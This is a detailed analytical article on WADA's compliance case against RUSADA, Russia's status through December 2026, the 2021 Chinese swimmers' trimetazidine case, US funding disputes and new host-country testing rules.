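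WADA also drew on earlier sports cases. CAS had held football clubs responsible for their supporters' behaviour, even when the clubs had done all they could to prevent trouble, and had held the Ukrainian club FC Karpaty strictly liable for match-fixing by its players. In the closest precedent, from 2016, the International Paralympic Committee suspended the Russian Paralympic Committee over the doping scheme. The Russian committee had neither taken part in the scheme nor controlled it, but CAS upheld the suspension because the committee had failed to ensure that Russia had a proper anti-doping programme.

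RUSADA answered that it had promised at most to use its best efforts. It said that even strict liability requires the accused to have caused the harm in some way, and that WADA had shown no such link. It argued that the football cases were different because they concerned associations disciplining their own members, whereas WADA and RUSADA were parties to a contract. A club could also escape liability by showing that the troublemakers were not its supporters, while RUSADA had no comparable defense. The Russian Paralympic Committee added that nobody can be liable for failing to do the impossible.

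The Russian Olympic Committee suggested that WADA was pursuing the wrong body. If the laboratory was at fault, WADA could discipline it under the laboratory standard, and if the state was at fault, the Code had an article on governments that failed to meet their obligations under the UNESCO convention. Neither route would have achieved much, because WADA had already suspended the laboratory's accreditation in 2015 and governments are not parties to the Code.

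The panel sided with WADA. In paragraph 599 of the award, it reasoned that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could defend itself by blaming its government. Governments could then undermine anti-doping work without consequences, and common rules would work only in countries whose authorities chose to respect them. The panel also held that a contract can validly require a party to deliver a result it cannot fully control, however hard and honestly it tries. It pointed out that the 2015 Code already had a similar rule, under which a country could lose the right to host events because its government had not ratified the UNESCO convention, even though a state is entitled not to ratify a treaty.

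RUSADA's own conduct also counted against it here. It had not objected to the condition or said that meeting it was impossible. RUSADA had told WADA that it was pressing the heads of Russian sport to comply, and the panel inferred from this that RUSADA knew it depended on others and had left the matter to the sports ministry. On 30 September 2019, before the case reached CAS, Ganus had written that a declaration of non-compliance was "necessary under the rules".

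This reasoning justifies the rule mainly by its usefulness rather than by what RUSADA deserved. WADA cannot bring a case against a government, so it acts against the agency and relies on the consequences to put indirect pressure on the government. RUSADA did get something in return for the risk, because WADA reinstated it on the basis of the promise. But it had less freedom to refuse than a commercial guarantor usually has, since the alternative was to remain non-compliant. The rule is also of little use unless the officials who control the evidence care about what their country loses.

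### The standard of proof

RUSADA said it had never accepted the balance of probabilities as the standard of proof. It wanted the panel to apply the general standard of Swiss law, under which a court must be convinced, on objective grounds, that the allegation is true. Failing that, it wanted the panel to apply the "comfortable satisfaction" standard, the only one in earlier versions of the Code. WADA replied that parties can choose a standard of proof by contract, however serious the accusation.

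The panel applied the balance of probabilities. The choice of standard did not affect the outcome, because WADA's evidence also met the Swiss standard, but it could decide a closer case. Under the current rules, an agency needs stronger evidence to establish that one athlete has doped than WADA needs to establish that a whole national agency has failed, and the second finding can bar every athlete in the country from competing under its flag. The lower standard is easy to defend in ordinary compliance cases, which are usually about whether an agency filed its forms or met a deadline, but harder to defend when someone is accused of forging evidence.

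### Whether the consequences had to be proportionate

The panel agreed with WADA that the breach could hardly have been more serious. It thought the Russian authorities had responded to the exposure of one cover-up by trying to cover up the cover-up, and that strong action was needed to deter a repeat. It also accepted WADA's use of the phrase "the Russian authorities", given the evidence that senior levels of government were involved.

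The parties argued at length over whether the measures were sanctions. RUSADA argued that they were, because it relied on protections associated with punishment, such as the presumption of innocence and the ban on collective punishment. The panel defined sanctions as measures designed to punish misconduct by the person they fall on, so only the fine on RUSADA qualified. The Russian parties had pointed out that WADA, in its own comment on the standard, refers to the need for "a meaningful sanction". The panel instead followed earlier CAS cases, in which it found no firm authority against WADA's position.

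WADA also argued that, because the measures were not sanctions, they did not have to be proportionate at all. If they did, it argued, the standard's tables of consequences were already proportionate, and a panel should reduce a consequence only if it was grossly excessive. According to RUSADA, the panel rejected the first two arguments and called proportionality "a fundamental tenet of natural justice". The panel also made its own assessment of what was proportionate, so WADA gained little from having established that the measures were not sanctions.

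A proportionate measure must be capable of achieving its aim and necessary for it, and the aim must justify the burden on the people affected. RUSADA argued that WADA's proposals met none of these conditions. It said WADA had not identified whose behaviour it hoped to change, had not shown that RUSADA or the athletes had anything to do with the tampering, and had offered no empirical evidence that milder measures would fail. RUSADA also argued that WADA had paid too little attention to the harm to athletes, who could lose sponsors, income and perhaps their careers.

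WADA said that the measures had to hurt if they were to change the Russian authorities' behaviour. Milder measures after the first scandal had not prevented a second. If Russia could now compete without restrictions, other governments would conclude that they could corrupt their anti-doping programmes and get away with it. The panel accepted the need for "a fundamental change in attitude" among Russia's public authorities.

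RUSADA's argument about effectiveness deserved a fuller answer. In 2017 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee and made Russian athletes compete under a different name, and a year later someone altered the data. This could equally mean that the measures were too mild or that Russian officials do not respond to such measures, in which case harsher ones would only hurt more athletes.

The athletes also complained of unequal treatment. WADA had previously found the national agencies of Nigeria and North Korea in breach of Critical requirements under the new standard, and neither case had affected those countries' athletes. WADA said those breaches were far less serious. According to WADA's legal note on the award, the panel dismissed the athletes' argument, along with others based on human rights and competition law. The panel also held that competing as a neutral did not violate an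 athlete's human dignity.

The timing of the award also mattered, because a revised compliance standard with milder starting consequences for a Critical breach was due to take effect on 1 January 2021. Under the revised standard, for example, excluding athletes at the outset was optional, and that initial exclusion no longer covered the Olympic and Paralympic Games. The larger of the two groups of Russian athletes argued that the panel would have to apply the milder rules if it issued the award after 1 January. The panel issued it on 17 December 2020 and applied the 2018 standard. WADA maintained that its proposals were justified under either version.

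### What WADA asked for and what the panel ordered

| Subject | WADA's request | The panel's order |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four years | Two years from the date of the award |
| Events covered | Olympic, Paralympic and Youth Olympic Games, world championships and events of other major organisers | Olympic and Paralympic Games and world championships only |
| Athletes and their support staff | Admission only for those who could show that they were not implicated | Refused; they could compete as neutrals without showing this |
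| Name and uniform | No "Russia", no national colours | Colours allowed; "Russia" allowed if "Neutral Athlete" or an equivalent was at least as prominent |
| Flag | Banned from official venues | Banned, except for spectators and limited use to identify technical officials |
| Anthem | Banned from official venues | Banned |
| Government officials | Banned from signatories' boards and from the events | Banned, with exceptions, including for anyone a head of state personally invited |
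| Leaders of the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees | Banned from the events | Refused |
| Hosting | No hosting or bidding; events already awarded to move if possible; no bid for the 2032 Games at any time | Granted for the events covered, without the separate ban on bidding for 2032 |
| Fine on RUSADA | 10% of its 2019 income or 100,000 US dollars, whichever was lower | Granted |
| WADA's investigation costs | Repayment as a condition of reinstatement | Granted: 1.27 million US dollars |
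| Costs of the arbitration | All of them, plus a contribution to WADA's legal costs | 80%, plus 400,000 Swiss francs |

The investigation costs that RUSADA had to pay were more than 12 times the largest fine that WADA could have obtained under its own request.

Halving the period from four years to two did not change which Olympics fell under the restrictions on athletes and the flag. WADA had requested those restrictions only for the first Summer Games and the first Winter Games of the four years. Both the Tokyo Games, postponed to 2021, and the Beijing Winter Games of February 2022 fell within the panel's two years. The reduction mattered more for world championships, seats on sports bodies' boards and hosting. For instance, the men's ice hockey world championship that St Petersburg was due to host in May 2023 fell within the four years but outside the two.

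### The reasons for the reductions

The panel gave its fullest explanation for refusing to make athletes prove that they were not implicated. WADA had proposed three conditions: no incriminating mention of the athlete in McLaren's evidence or the whistleblower's copy of the database, no sign that anyone had altered the athlete's data, and a minimum number of passed doping tests before the event. WADA presented these conditions as a concession, because the 2018 standard's starting point for a Critical breach was to exclude all the country's athletes.

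According to WADA's note, the panel found it "excessively burdensome and inappropriate" to place this burden on the athletes. Some might have had to search more than 23 terabytes of data, perhaps in vain, to find out whether it mentioned them. The panel also expected long investigations, followed by lawsuits over individual athletes, and it wanted to end the dispute. The IOC had estimated that the testing condition could require 8,000 to 10,000 tests, and it thought that WADA, which held the data, should do the checking itself.

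WADA regretted this ruling more than any other. The panel acknowledged that the tampering would probably make it harder to identify the athletes who took part in the doping scheme, but it still let athletes compete unless they faced a doping case. Athletes who avoided a case because of the deletions could therefore still compete.

The panel counted the missing evidence against RUSADA when deciding whether it had broken its promise, because RUSADA had undertaken to get the data delivered intact. It did not count that evidence against the athletes when deciding who could compete, because they had made no such promise and could not have protected the laboratory's disks. The rest of the sporting world therefore faced the risk of competing against Russians whose doping could no longer be proved. WADA's rule would have caught more of the guilty, but it would also have shut out innocent athletes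 who could not prove their innocence because somebody else had destroyed the records. The panel's choice is defensible, though an athlete who lost to a doped Russian might disagree.

The panel explained other points less fully. WADA complained that the award did not comprehensively explain why the panel had refused the full set of consequences. The panel spent about seven paragraphs on the four-year period, compared with about sixty on whether WADA had received authentic data. On uniforms, the panel said it was balancing WADA's wish to separate the athletes from Russia against the concern that neutrality should not burden clean athletes for longer than was justified. That supports a milder rule, but it does not explain why the word "Russia" could appear on a tracksuit as long as "Neutral Athlete" was equally prominent.

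Any panel would find it hard to explain why two years is right and three is not. But this was the first case under the standard, and lawyers in the next one will want to know what shortened the period, which the panel did not explain in detail. If it was concern for the athletes, a signatory whose athletes are not at risk should not expect a reduction. If it was RUSADA's lack of involvement in the tampering, the panel would have been weakening the strict liability it had just upheld.

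The panel upheld the fine even though RUSADA was not involved in the misconduct. The standard allowed a fine only if there were aggravating factors, and RUSADA argued that these had to come from its own behaviour. WADA replied that if a third party's misconduct makes a signatory non-compliant, that misconduct can also aggravate the breach. The panel found that there were aggravating factors.

### The reactions, and why nobody appealed

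The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) and WADA both thought the outcome too weak, though WADA also emphasised what it had won. The panel had upheld the compliance standard, its application to a signatory that had never expressly accepted it, and strict liability for government interference. It had also awarded WADA 400,000 francs towards its legal costs. WADA believed this was several times more than CAS had ever awarded a party, and took it as a sign that it had largely won.

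RUSADA, by contrast, said that the panel had punished it for breaking an obligation it could not have fulfilled, even though WADA had acknowledged its progress. It accused the panel of treating silence as consent and of fitting its reasoning to a result chosen in advance. It also complained that the panel had hardly discussed the presumption of innocence or collective punishment, though it conceded that the reductions may have made those questions less pressing.

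The panel relied on several things that RUSADA had done, so the complaint about silence is overstated. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because nobody had shown that RUSADA did anything wrong and WADA's own review committee had described its anti-doping work as effective. The panel answered that the compliance system could not function if an agency's innocence were a defence. That explains why WADA needs the rule, but it doesn't make the result fairer to RUSADA's staff.

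RUSADA welcomed the reductions as a rejection of WADA's attempt to punish Russian sport collectively. It said they were its main reason for not challenging the award before the Swiss Federal Tribunal, and also cited the interests of Russian athletes and the need for legal certainty. A successful challenge would have set aside the reductions as well as the finding of non-compliance, and WADA could then have asked for the full four years again.

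WADA did not appeal to the Tribunal either, and did not explain why in its legal note. It had little to gain, because the Tribunal reviews arbitral awards on narrow grounds and a complaint that a panel had been too lenient was unlikely to succeed. WADA would also have been attacking an award that had upheld its compliance standard the first time anyone challenged that standard.

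## How a signatory is reinstated, and Russia's status since 2022

The restrictions that CAS imposed in 2020 ended on 17 December 2022, but RUSADA is still non-compliant as of December 2026. A signatory has to meet its reinstatement conditions, and WADA's Executive Committee has to agree that it has, whereas an athlete can generally return to competition once a ban ends.

### What a signatory has to prove

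If a signatory disputes the reinstatement conditions in WADA's formal notice, CAS decides whether they are necessary and proportionate. Under the 2027 version of WADA's compliance standard, every signatory must:

- correct in full everything that led to the finding;
- show that it is ready, willing and able to meet all its obligations under the Code, free of improper outside interference;
- have observed all the consequences of the finding;
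- pay WADA's costs, including those of any special investigation, the CAS case and supervision since the finding.

The Executive Committee can add conditions to suit the case. Access to the Moscow data was one during RUSADA's first period of non-compliance.

The second condition is the broadest. If WADA finds new faults while a signatory is non-compliant, the signatory gets the usual deadlines to correct them, but the Executive Committee can also refuse to reinstate it until it has corrected those graded Critical or High Priority. A signatory can therefore fix every fault in the original case and still remain non-compliant because of new ones, which is roughly what happened to RUSADA.

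A signatory that cannot pay all the costs at once may get an instalment plan, and WADA can reinstate it while it still owes money. If the signatory then misses an instalment, the standard is inconsistent about how serious the breach is. One article classes it as High Priority, while the annex that grades the requirements lists it as Critical. The difference could matter a great deal to a small federation, because the fine for a Critical breach has no cap.

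### Who decides

WADA's staff monitor the signatory's progress and may audit the signatory again. Once they believe it has met every condition, they tell the Compliance Review Committee. If the committee agrees, it recommends reinstatement to the Executive Committee, the only body in WADA that can grant it. The review committee can also recommend letting an agency resume some of its work before reinstatement, under supervision.

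A signatory that disputes WADA's refusal to reinstate it can take the case to CAS within 21 days. It must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it has met all the conditions, whereas in the original case WADA had to prove the breach. Shifting the burden is reasonable because the signatory has the records that would show whether it has improved. The shift also means that the signatory loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

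WADA continues to monitor a signatory closely after reinstatement, and its Executive Committee can attach further conditions, such as an audit by a certain date. Breaking one of these conditions counts as a new non-conformity.

Normally the consequences last until reinstatement, so a signatory regains its status and its privileges together. The 2020 panel instead set a fixed two-year term for its main restrictions. When the term ended, the award no longer prevented Russian teams from using their flag and anthem, but RUSADA still had to meet the panel's reinstatement conditions.

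A month before the term ended, WADA (2022) announced that its staff would begin their formal assessment only after 17 December. The review committee and the Executive Committee would consider the case after that. WADA's president, Bańka, said that trust in Russia's anti-doping system was still very low and that WADA would check every condition rather than "simply accepting anyone's word for it".

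### The dispute over Russia's sports law

By then WADA had also found, in a remote audit of RUSADA in September 2022, that Russia's federal sports law did not conform to the 2021 Code. A year later the law was unchanged. On 22 September 2023 WADA's Executive Committee alleged non-compliance again and proposed new consequences and reinstatement conditions. RUSADA disputed all of them the following month. WADA (2023) explained that RUSADA could not be reinstated until it had met the conditions in the 2020 award and the problem with the law had been solved.

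RUSADA replied in its *Position of the Russian Anti-Doping Agency regarding the decision of the WADA* that it was not a government body and had no right to pass or even propose legislation. It pointed out that the Code requires signatories to implement its provisions "according to their authority and within their relevant spheres of responsibility".

CAS rejected a similar argument in 2020, when it held RUSADA to a commitment that only others could fulfil. RUSADA's argument about wording is somewhat stronger this time, because the earlier data condition required it to "procure" a specific result, whereas the passage it quoted limits a signatory's duty to what lies within its authority. But the compliance standard lists adopting legislation "where necessary" as a Critical requirement, and a non-compliant signatory must secure its government's help if it needs it.

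Like RUSADA, South Africa's agency disputed an allegation based on its country's legislation, and CAS (2023) announced on 23 November that it had registered both cases. It said that each panel would normally decide within three months of being formed, unless the parties asked for more time or the circumstances were exceptional. RUSADA's case was still unresolved more than two and a half years later.

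The delay benefited Russia because the old restrictions had expired and RUSADA's objection had put the new consequences on hold. RUSADA was non-compliant, but the finding had much milder consequences for Russian sport than in 2021 and 2022. The rule that suspends disputed consequences protects signatories from wrongful accusations, but it works badly when a process meant to take three months takes years.

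The lower house of the Russian parliament eventually took up the law and gave it a first reading on 22 July 2025, according to RUSADA's *The State Duma has adopted in the first reading a draft law* (2025). The sports ministry had prepared the bill with RUSADA's staff and other federal bodies, so RUSADA had at least some influence over legislation it could not pass itself.

President Vladimir Putin signed the amendments in June 2026 and the government published them on 24 June, according to Балакирев's *Антидопинговое законодательство в РФ приведено в соответствие с кодексом WADA* on Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's news site. This was three years and nine months after the audit. The amendments give RUSADA a formal place in the law on sport and require it to be a signatory and to publish the international rules on its website. They also require anti-doping work in Russia to follow the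 Code as well as the country's treaties. Athletics Illustrated, a running magazine, added that Russia's own anti-doping rules must incorporate the Code's provisions and that sports federations and professional leagues must comply with anti-doping rules.

### Russia's position in December 2026

In an interview reported on 3 August, Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said that the country was leaving the CAS proceedings with a settlement. He expected WADA to drop its complaint soon, send auditors and then put reinstatement to its Executive Committee, possibly in the autumn. Балакирев (2026), in *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*, also quoted him as saying that Russia was discussing with WADA how to pay its overdue contributions.

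Under the 2027 text, CAS and both parties must publicly report a settlement, including the reasons and any conditions. So far the evidence for this settlement comes from the Russian side, and it is unclear whether CAS has formally closed the case.

The audit is a bigger obstacle. According to eNCA, WADA concluded in November 2023 that it would have to visit Russia in person, but acknowledged that the war in Ukraine made this difficult. RUSADA's director general, Veronika Loginova, told TASS in September 2026 that WADA's experts still considered a visit unsafe. She said the two sides were in talks and RUSADA was ready for an audit at any time, according to Lenta.ru's *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России* (2026).

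WADA audited RUSADA remotely in 2022, but it has reason to be more careful with records from Moscow. A visit would not remove all doubt, since the Moscow laboratory's administrator erased part of a server in January 2019 while WADA's team was in the building. But a visit would let auditors choose files on the spot and question staff in person.

RUSADA cannot make Moscow safe for foreign auditors, and WADA cannot reasonably send staff somewhere it considers dangerous. RUSADA could ask CAS to rule that it has met the conditions, but it might struggle to prove this without an independent inspection. Meeting in a neutral country could help with interviews and documents, but it would not show auditors how the agency works from day to day.

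*В WADA заявили о сохранении низкого доверия к антидопинговой системе России* (Ушакова, 2026) reported that Bańka told Reuters on 26 November that WADA's trust in RUSADA remained limited. Lenta.ru's *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе* (2026) quoted him as calling it "very low", the words he had used four years earlier. He also wanted the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for sports federations, to test Russian athletes as often as possible, because he considered only its tests adequate.

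The WADA president's trust is not a condition of reinstatement, and RUSADA could fairly object if WADA treated it as one. But the president, Bańka, sits on the Executive Committee, which must judge whether RUSADA is able and willing to follow the Code without interference, so his view of its testing is relevant.

WADA confirmed on 6 November that RUSADA was non-compliant, and nothing in Bańka's remarks three weeks later suggests that this had changed. As of early December 2026, Russia has amended the law, but there is no public confirmation that the CAS case is closed or that an on-site audit has taken place. After those steps, the review committee would still have to recommend reinstatement and the Executive Committee would have to approve it.

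RUSADA must also bring its rules into line with the new Code by 1 January 2027. Lenta.ru reported in September that the agency had drafted a new version and planned to present it at a national forum in November. If Russia does not adopt compliant rules in time, WADA will have a new Critical fault to pursue, and the Executive Committee could make correcting it a further condition of reinstatement.

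### The separate suspension over Ukraine

RUSADA's status is separate from the International Olympic Committee's suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, though people often confuse the two. The IOC imposed that suspension in October 2023 because the Russian committee had recognised regional Olympic councils in occupied parts of Ukraine, as Global News' *Russia at the Olympics?* (2026) explained. The suspension did not concern laboratory data or the sports law.

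The IOC provisionally lifted the suspension on 7 July 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IOC lifts Russia suspension, athletes to return to international competitions* (2026). The suspension and RUSADA's non-compliance are separate, so ending one does not end the other.

Other sports bodies had begun readmitting Russians earlier. Garvey (2026), in *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?*, traced the change to September 2025, when members of the International Paralympic Committee voted against keeping its restrictions on Russians. Russian athletes won eight gold medals at the Winter Paralympics in March 2026. The judo federation had restored full participation before most other sports bodies.

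Russian athletes are therefore returning to international sport faster than their national agency is regaining WADA's confidence. ta3's *Rusi sa môžu vrátiť na olympiádu, WADA však zostáva v strehu* (2026) reported that WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, said in August that WADA would be "vigilant" in monitoring them before the next Olympics. The return also reduces WADA's leverage. If Russian teams can already compete, their government has less reason to resolve the agency's status quickly, at least until CAS orders new restrictions.

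### Athletes sanctioned using the Moscow data

While RUSADA's status remained unsettled, sports bodies were pursuing individual athletes using the database and stored samples that WADA had brought back from Moscow in 2019. WADA counted 166 convictions by November 2022, 28 of them since the end of July. A year later, eNCA reported more than 220 sanctions. Because the cases draw on both sources, these totals do not measure the value of the database alone.

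A recent case shows how slow this work can be. The laboratory's data indicated that samples collected from four Russian rowers in June and July 2014 contained three steroids: trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone. On 13 April 2021, the International Testing Agency accused the rowers of using banned substances. The case went to the Anti-Doping Division of CAS that November, and the division ruled against all four on 13 April 2026, exactly five years after the accusation. The agency announced the decision on 27 November, and the parties could still appeal.

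Three of the rowers received bans of two years and three months, backdated to the day of the notification, so the bans had ended in July 2023, almost three years before the ruling. The fourth received no ban. All four lost their results from the date of the relevant sample in 2014 to the end of 2015, along with any medals and prize money, but the crews they had beaten had waited more than a decade for that correction.

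### Whether WADA should have reinstated RUSADA in 2018

These cases relied on the laboratory's own files, which WADA could not have obtained if Russia had kept the building closed. WADA gained access after reinstating RUSADA in September 2018 on the promise that the data would follow. Critics thought WADA should have insisted on getting the data first.

Russia missed the deadline of 31 December 2018, but WADA copied the data in January and left RUSADA's status unchanged. Travis Tygart, the head of the United States Anti-Doping Agency, was among the most outspoken critics of this decision. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Executive Committee Decision*, he accepted that it was good to have the data but objected that nobody had yet verified it. He also complained that the system held athletes strictly accountable but let states corrupt the Olympic Games.

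In December 2019, after WADA's experts had found the tampering, USADA CEO Travis Tygart accused WADA of breaking its word. He said in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* that WADA had promised in 2018 to use its toughest sanction if Russia failed again, but then did not seek a complete ban.

The reinstatement is easy to criticize because WADA granted it before Russia had delivered anything, and Russia then delivered altered files. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that WADA would soften its conditions if they held out long enough.

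But WADA had less leverage than its critics implied. RUSADA had been non-compliant for almost three years, the laboratory was still sealed, and the sports minister had offered access to it only after reinstatement. WADA also could not apply the tougher consequences introduced in April 2018 to a finding made in 2015. Holding out might have worked eventually, but nothing in the previous three years suggested it would.

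Reinstatement also gave WADA the enforceable promise on which it built the 2020 case.

The timetable is harder to defend. WADA did not start copying the data until 16 weeks after the reinstatement, and most of the tampering that the CAS panel described happened during those weeks. WADA could have demanded a forensic copy within days, or made the reinstatement lapse automatically if the copy was late. Russia might have refused, but in his letter the minister had already accepted the principle of access after reinstatement, so a much earlier date would not have contradicted his offer.

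The conditional reinstatement was probably justified, but WADA handled it carelessly. It led to more than 220 sanctions and proof of the tampering, which is a lot to gain from restoring a status that had few consequences at the time. Nobody can show that these terms were the only way to get the data, because WADA did not try a shorter deadline or a reinstatement that took effect only when the data was delivered.

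## Who checks WADA and the Court of Arbitration for Sport

WADA relied on its own judgement when it reinstated RUSADA in 2018, and it does so whenever it decides whether to appeal a national agency's decision to clear its own athletes. Its most disputed decision of this kind concerned 23 Chinese swimmers in 2021. The public learned of it in April 2024, and the United States has not paid its WADA dues for any year since 2023.

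### Twenty-three swimmers

The fullest account of the case is the *Investigation Report* (2024), which Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, wrote for WADA after the case became public.

From 31 December 2020 to 3 January 2021, China held a national swimming competition in Shijiazhuang. Testers collected 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers. Of these, 28 samples from 23 swimmers contained trimetazidine, the heart drug that Valieva tested positive for a year later. The concentrations were very low, between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre, and a few swimmers tested positive on one day and negative on another.

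Shijiazhuang was facing a new wave of COVID-19, so the Beijing laboratory disinfected the samples and froze them for 30 days. It reported the results on 14 March 2021, and China's national agency, CHINADA, told WADA about them two days later.

Under the rules, CHINADA should then have notified the swimmers, suspended them provisionally and left it to them to explain where the drug came from. Instead, it investigated the source itself with help from the public authorities, who took 910 samples at the hotel where the swimmers had stayed. They found traces of trimetazidine in carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. On 15 June CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and closed the cases without finding a violation.

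Nobody established how the drug had got into the kitchen. The investigators found none in the food or inside the containers, which the staff had refilled since the competition, and they found no hotel employee who took it. The nearest factory that made the drug was more than 200 kilometres away.

WADA had until 4 August to appeal to CAS. Its science director, Olivier Rabin, estimated that a swimmer would have had to swallow a few micrograms, which he thought was a lot for an accident. His colleague Irene Mazzoni also found the contamination explanation hard to believe. But neither could disprove it, and an outside law firm had advised that an appeal was unlikely to succeed. WADA closed the case on 31 July. The international swimming federation had filed an appeal in mid-July to protect its own deadline, and withdrew it a week later. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics,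 and some won medals.

### Whether WADA should have appealed

The case for contamination is fairly strong. The 23 swimmers came from seven clubs, had stayed in one hotel and had similar traces of the same drug in their urine. Xavier Declèves, a pharmacologist whom Cottier consulted, ruled out that they had taken effective doses during the competition. One swimmer who tested positive on all three days had tested negative on 22 December, so any course of doping would have had to begin after that test and end by about 28 December. Cottier thought this barely possible for one swimmer and highly unlikely for 23 at seven clubs.

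However, Declèves also said that the measurements alone could neither confirm nor exclude contamination. The argument for contamination rests mainly on the number of swimmers and their shared hotel. A law firm that Cottier consulted suggested that WADA could have looked into microdosing, which means taking small amounts that may show up in some tests and not in others. WADA replied that, according to the manufacturer's data, the swimmers had not taken a large enough dose to have an effect.

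Under strict liability, even accidental contamination is a violation. If CHINADA had accepted the contamination and followed the rules, it would have found 23 no-fault violations. The swimmers would have lost their results from that competition, and the cases would probably have become public. WADA said that it had never appealed merely to turn a dropped case into a no-fault violation. It had also accepted similar shortcuts after earlier group contaminations, including one that affected 109 footballers at the under-17 World Cup in Mexico in 2011. The Mexican case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the footballers had tested positive for clenbuterol, which farmers in the region commonly gave to cattle, whereas no group of athletes had ever tested positive for trimetazidine because of food.

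WADA did appeal when a Russian tribunal decided that Valieva bore no fault for the same drug. This difference in treatment helps explain why people suspected WADA of favouring China, but it doesn't prove them right, because Valieva was a single athlete with no pattern of positive tests to support her explanation.

WADA's decision not to appeal is defensible, because an appeal would probably have done little more than disqualify some domestic results. WADA's failure to object to CHINADA's procedure is much harder to defend.

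### Cottier's review and its critics

WADA asked Cottier whether its handling of the case showed any sign of bias towards China or improper interference, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no bias or interference, and he considered the decision reasonable because WADA had doubts but no alternative explanation at least as plausible as contamination. This standard is demanding for WADA, because in an ordinary case the athlete has to prove where the drug came from and the other side does not need an alternative explanation.

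Cottier examined his evidence carefully. Forensic specialists from the University of Lausanne searched WADA's database and confirmed that he had everything relevant. He also looked into a phone call between WADA's director general, Niggli, and China's vice-minister of sport, who sat on WADA's Foundation Board. During the call, on 16 June 2021, the day after CHINADA's decision, the vice-minister brought up the swimmers and offered to have CHINADA answer questions. Cottier found the call suspicious at first, but WADA's records showed that its purpose was to discuss the Beijing laboratory before the 2022 Winter Games.

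He did not decide whether the swimmers had doped, which he considered a matter for CAS. He did not formally interview the WADA staff who had handled the case. The Beijing laboratory still had the samples, but he saw no point in having them reanalysed, since nobody had alleged that the results were false. His finding of no favouritism therefore rests mostly on the answers WADA's departments gave him and on documents, which are good evidence of what the staff did but less reliable for showing why they failed to act.

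WADA's staff did very little for three months. CHINADA wrote to WADA on 16 March, 7 April, 31 May and 8 June, and its April letter made clear that CHINADA was not following the normal procedure. WADA's departments passed that letter around, and nobody objected. Cottier called the silence "curious" and had the impression that each department had expected another to speak up. He also criticised WADA's records, a disordered series of emails with no formal decision at the end, and noted that WADA had not told anyone outside the agency that it had closed the case. A working group later recommended a better filing system, an alarm in WADA's test database and a framework for deciding which cases its investigators should take on, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation*.

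Tygart, the head of the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), complained in a statement that WADA had handpicked the investigator and severely limited his scope. After the full report came out, USADA called for a new inquiry in which neutral third parties would choose the investigator and set the scope. The complaint about scope is sound, and Cottier himself stressed how narrow his questions were. The choice of investigator also looks bad, because Niggli made the first contact with Cottier and had taken part in the phone call. None of this shows that Cottier's answers were wrong. USADA also has its own interests, because it is a signatory that WADA monitors.

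The more basic problem is that hardly anyone could have challenged CHINADA's decision. Neither USADA nor the swimmers' rivals could appeal a Chinese ruling on Chinese athletes. The international federation could, but its executive director told Cottier that, to his knowledge, it had never appealed a national agency's decision unless WADA had done so too. In practice, the federation's right of appeal added little to WADA's.

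### The American money

The United States has withheld its dues to WADA over the swimmers and the agency's earlier response to the Russian scandal. A Mile A Minute reported that, by WADA's count, the country owes 11,425,221 US dollars, made up of about 3.6 million for 2024, 3.8 million for 2025 and 4.0 million for 2026. The payments stopped under President Biden and have not resumed under President Trump.

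If a government doesn't pay its dues, WADA can lose twice that amount, because the Olympic movement matches what governments contribute. The American dues for 2026 equal between 7% and 8% of that year's budget of roughly 52 million dollars. If the United States didn't pay and the Olympic movement withheld the matching sum, WADA would lose about 15% of its budget.

WADA is already short of money. It ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024 and has since cut travel, left posts empty and reduced research grants. In November 2026, its chief operating officer, Stuart Kemp, told the Foundation Board that the risk and audit committee now regards finances as WADA's biggest risk (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The budget will still grow by 8.5% in 2027, so WADA is under strain but not close to collapse. Russia has not paid either. It blames sanctions and says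 a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the money it sent for 2023.

Under WADA's statutes, a country that doesn't pay loses its government seats on the Executive Committee and the Foundation Board. The United States lost its Executive Committee seat on 1 January 2025. A federal spending law signed in February 2026 set aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors have reviewed the agency. WADA rejected that condition. A funder can reasonably ask for an audit, especially after Cottier found WADA's records in such disorder, but auditors could not establish how the drug entered the swimmers' bodies.

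WADA has also considered barring officials from major events if their governments withhold funding. Governments do not sign the Code, so WADA's power to do this is doubtful. A Council of Europe committee on anti-doping discussed a legal opinion on that question in 2025, and WADA's Executive Committee put off a decision in March 2026.

### Host countries and the Los Angeles Games

The next dispute was over the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that the host country's anti-doping agency have no role in planning tests, choosing which athletes to test or managing results at major events. The group wanted this to be mandatory, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026).

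On 10 September the Executive Committee unanimously approved a narrower rule than the one WADA had proposed in July. It applies automatically only to the Olympic and Paralympic Games, and federations may choose to adopt it for their own events. Testers from the host country may not test that country's athletes either, unless no other arrangement is reasonably practicable. The host's agency can still teach athletes about doping and share intelligence. Niggli explained that some people consulted had worried about cost and logistics.

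The American government had tried to stop the changes. On 4 September Sara Carter, the director of the White House drug policy office, wrote to the IOC's president, Kirsty Coventry, urging the IOC's representatives on the committee to vote against them. Carter argued that the changes would raise costs, complicate the organisers' work and make it harder to deliver the "cleanest Olympic Games in history", according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). She also complained that WADA had marked the amendments confidential and that the United States had learned of them only as an observer at a European meeting in early September, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. WADA had invited comments on its draft in July, so she was presumably complaining about the revised text.

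WADA's vice-president, Yang Yang, said in June that the Olympics already used an independent process. If so, much of the rule only makes existing practice compulsory. The limits on who may collect samples could matter more in Los Angeles, because the organisers may need to bring in more testers from abroad.

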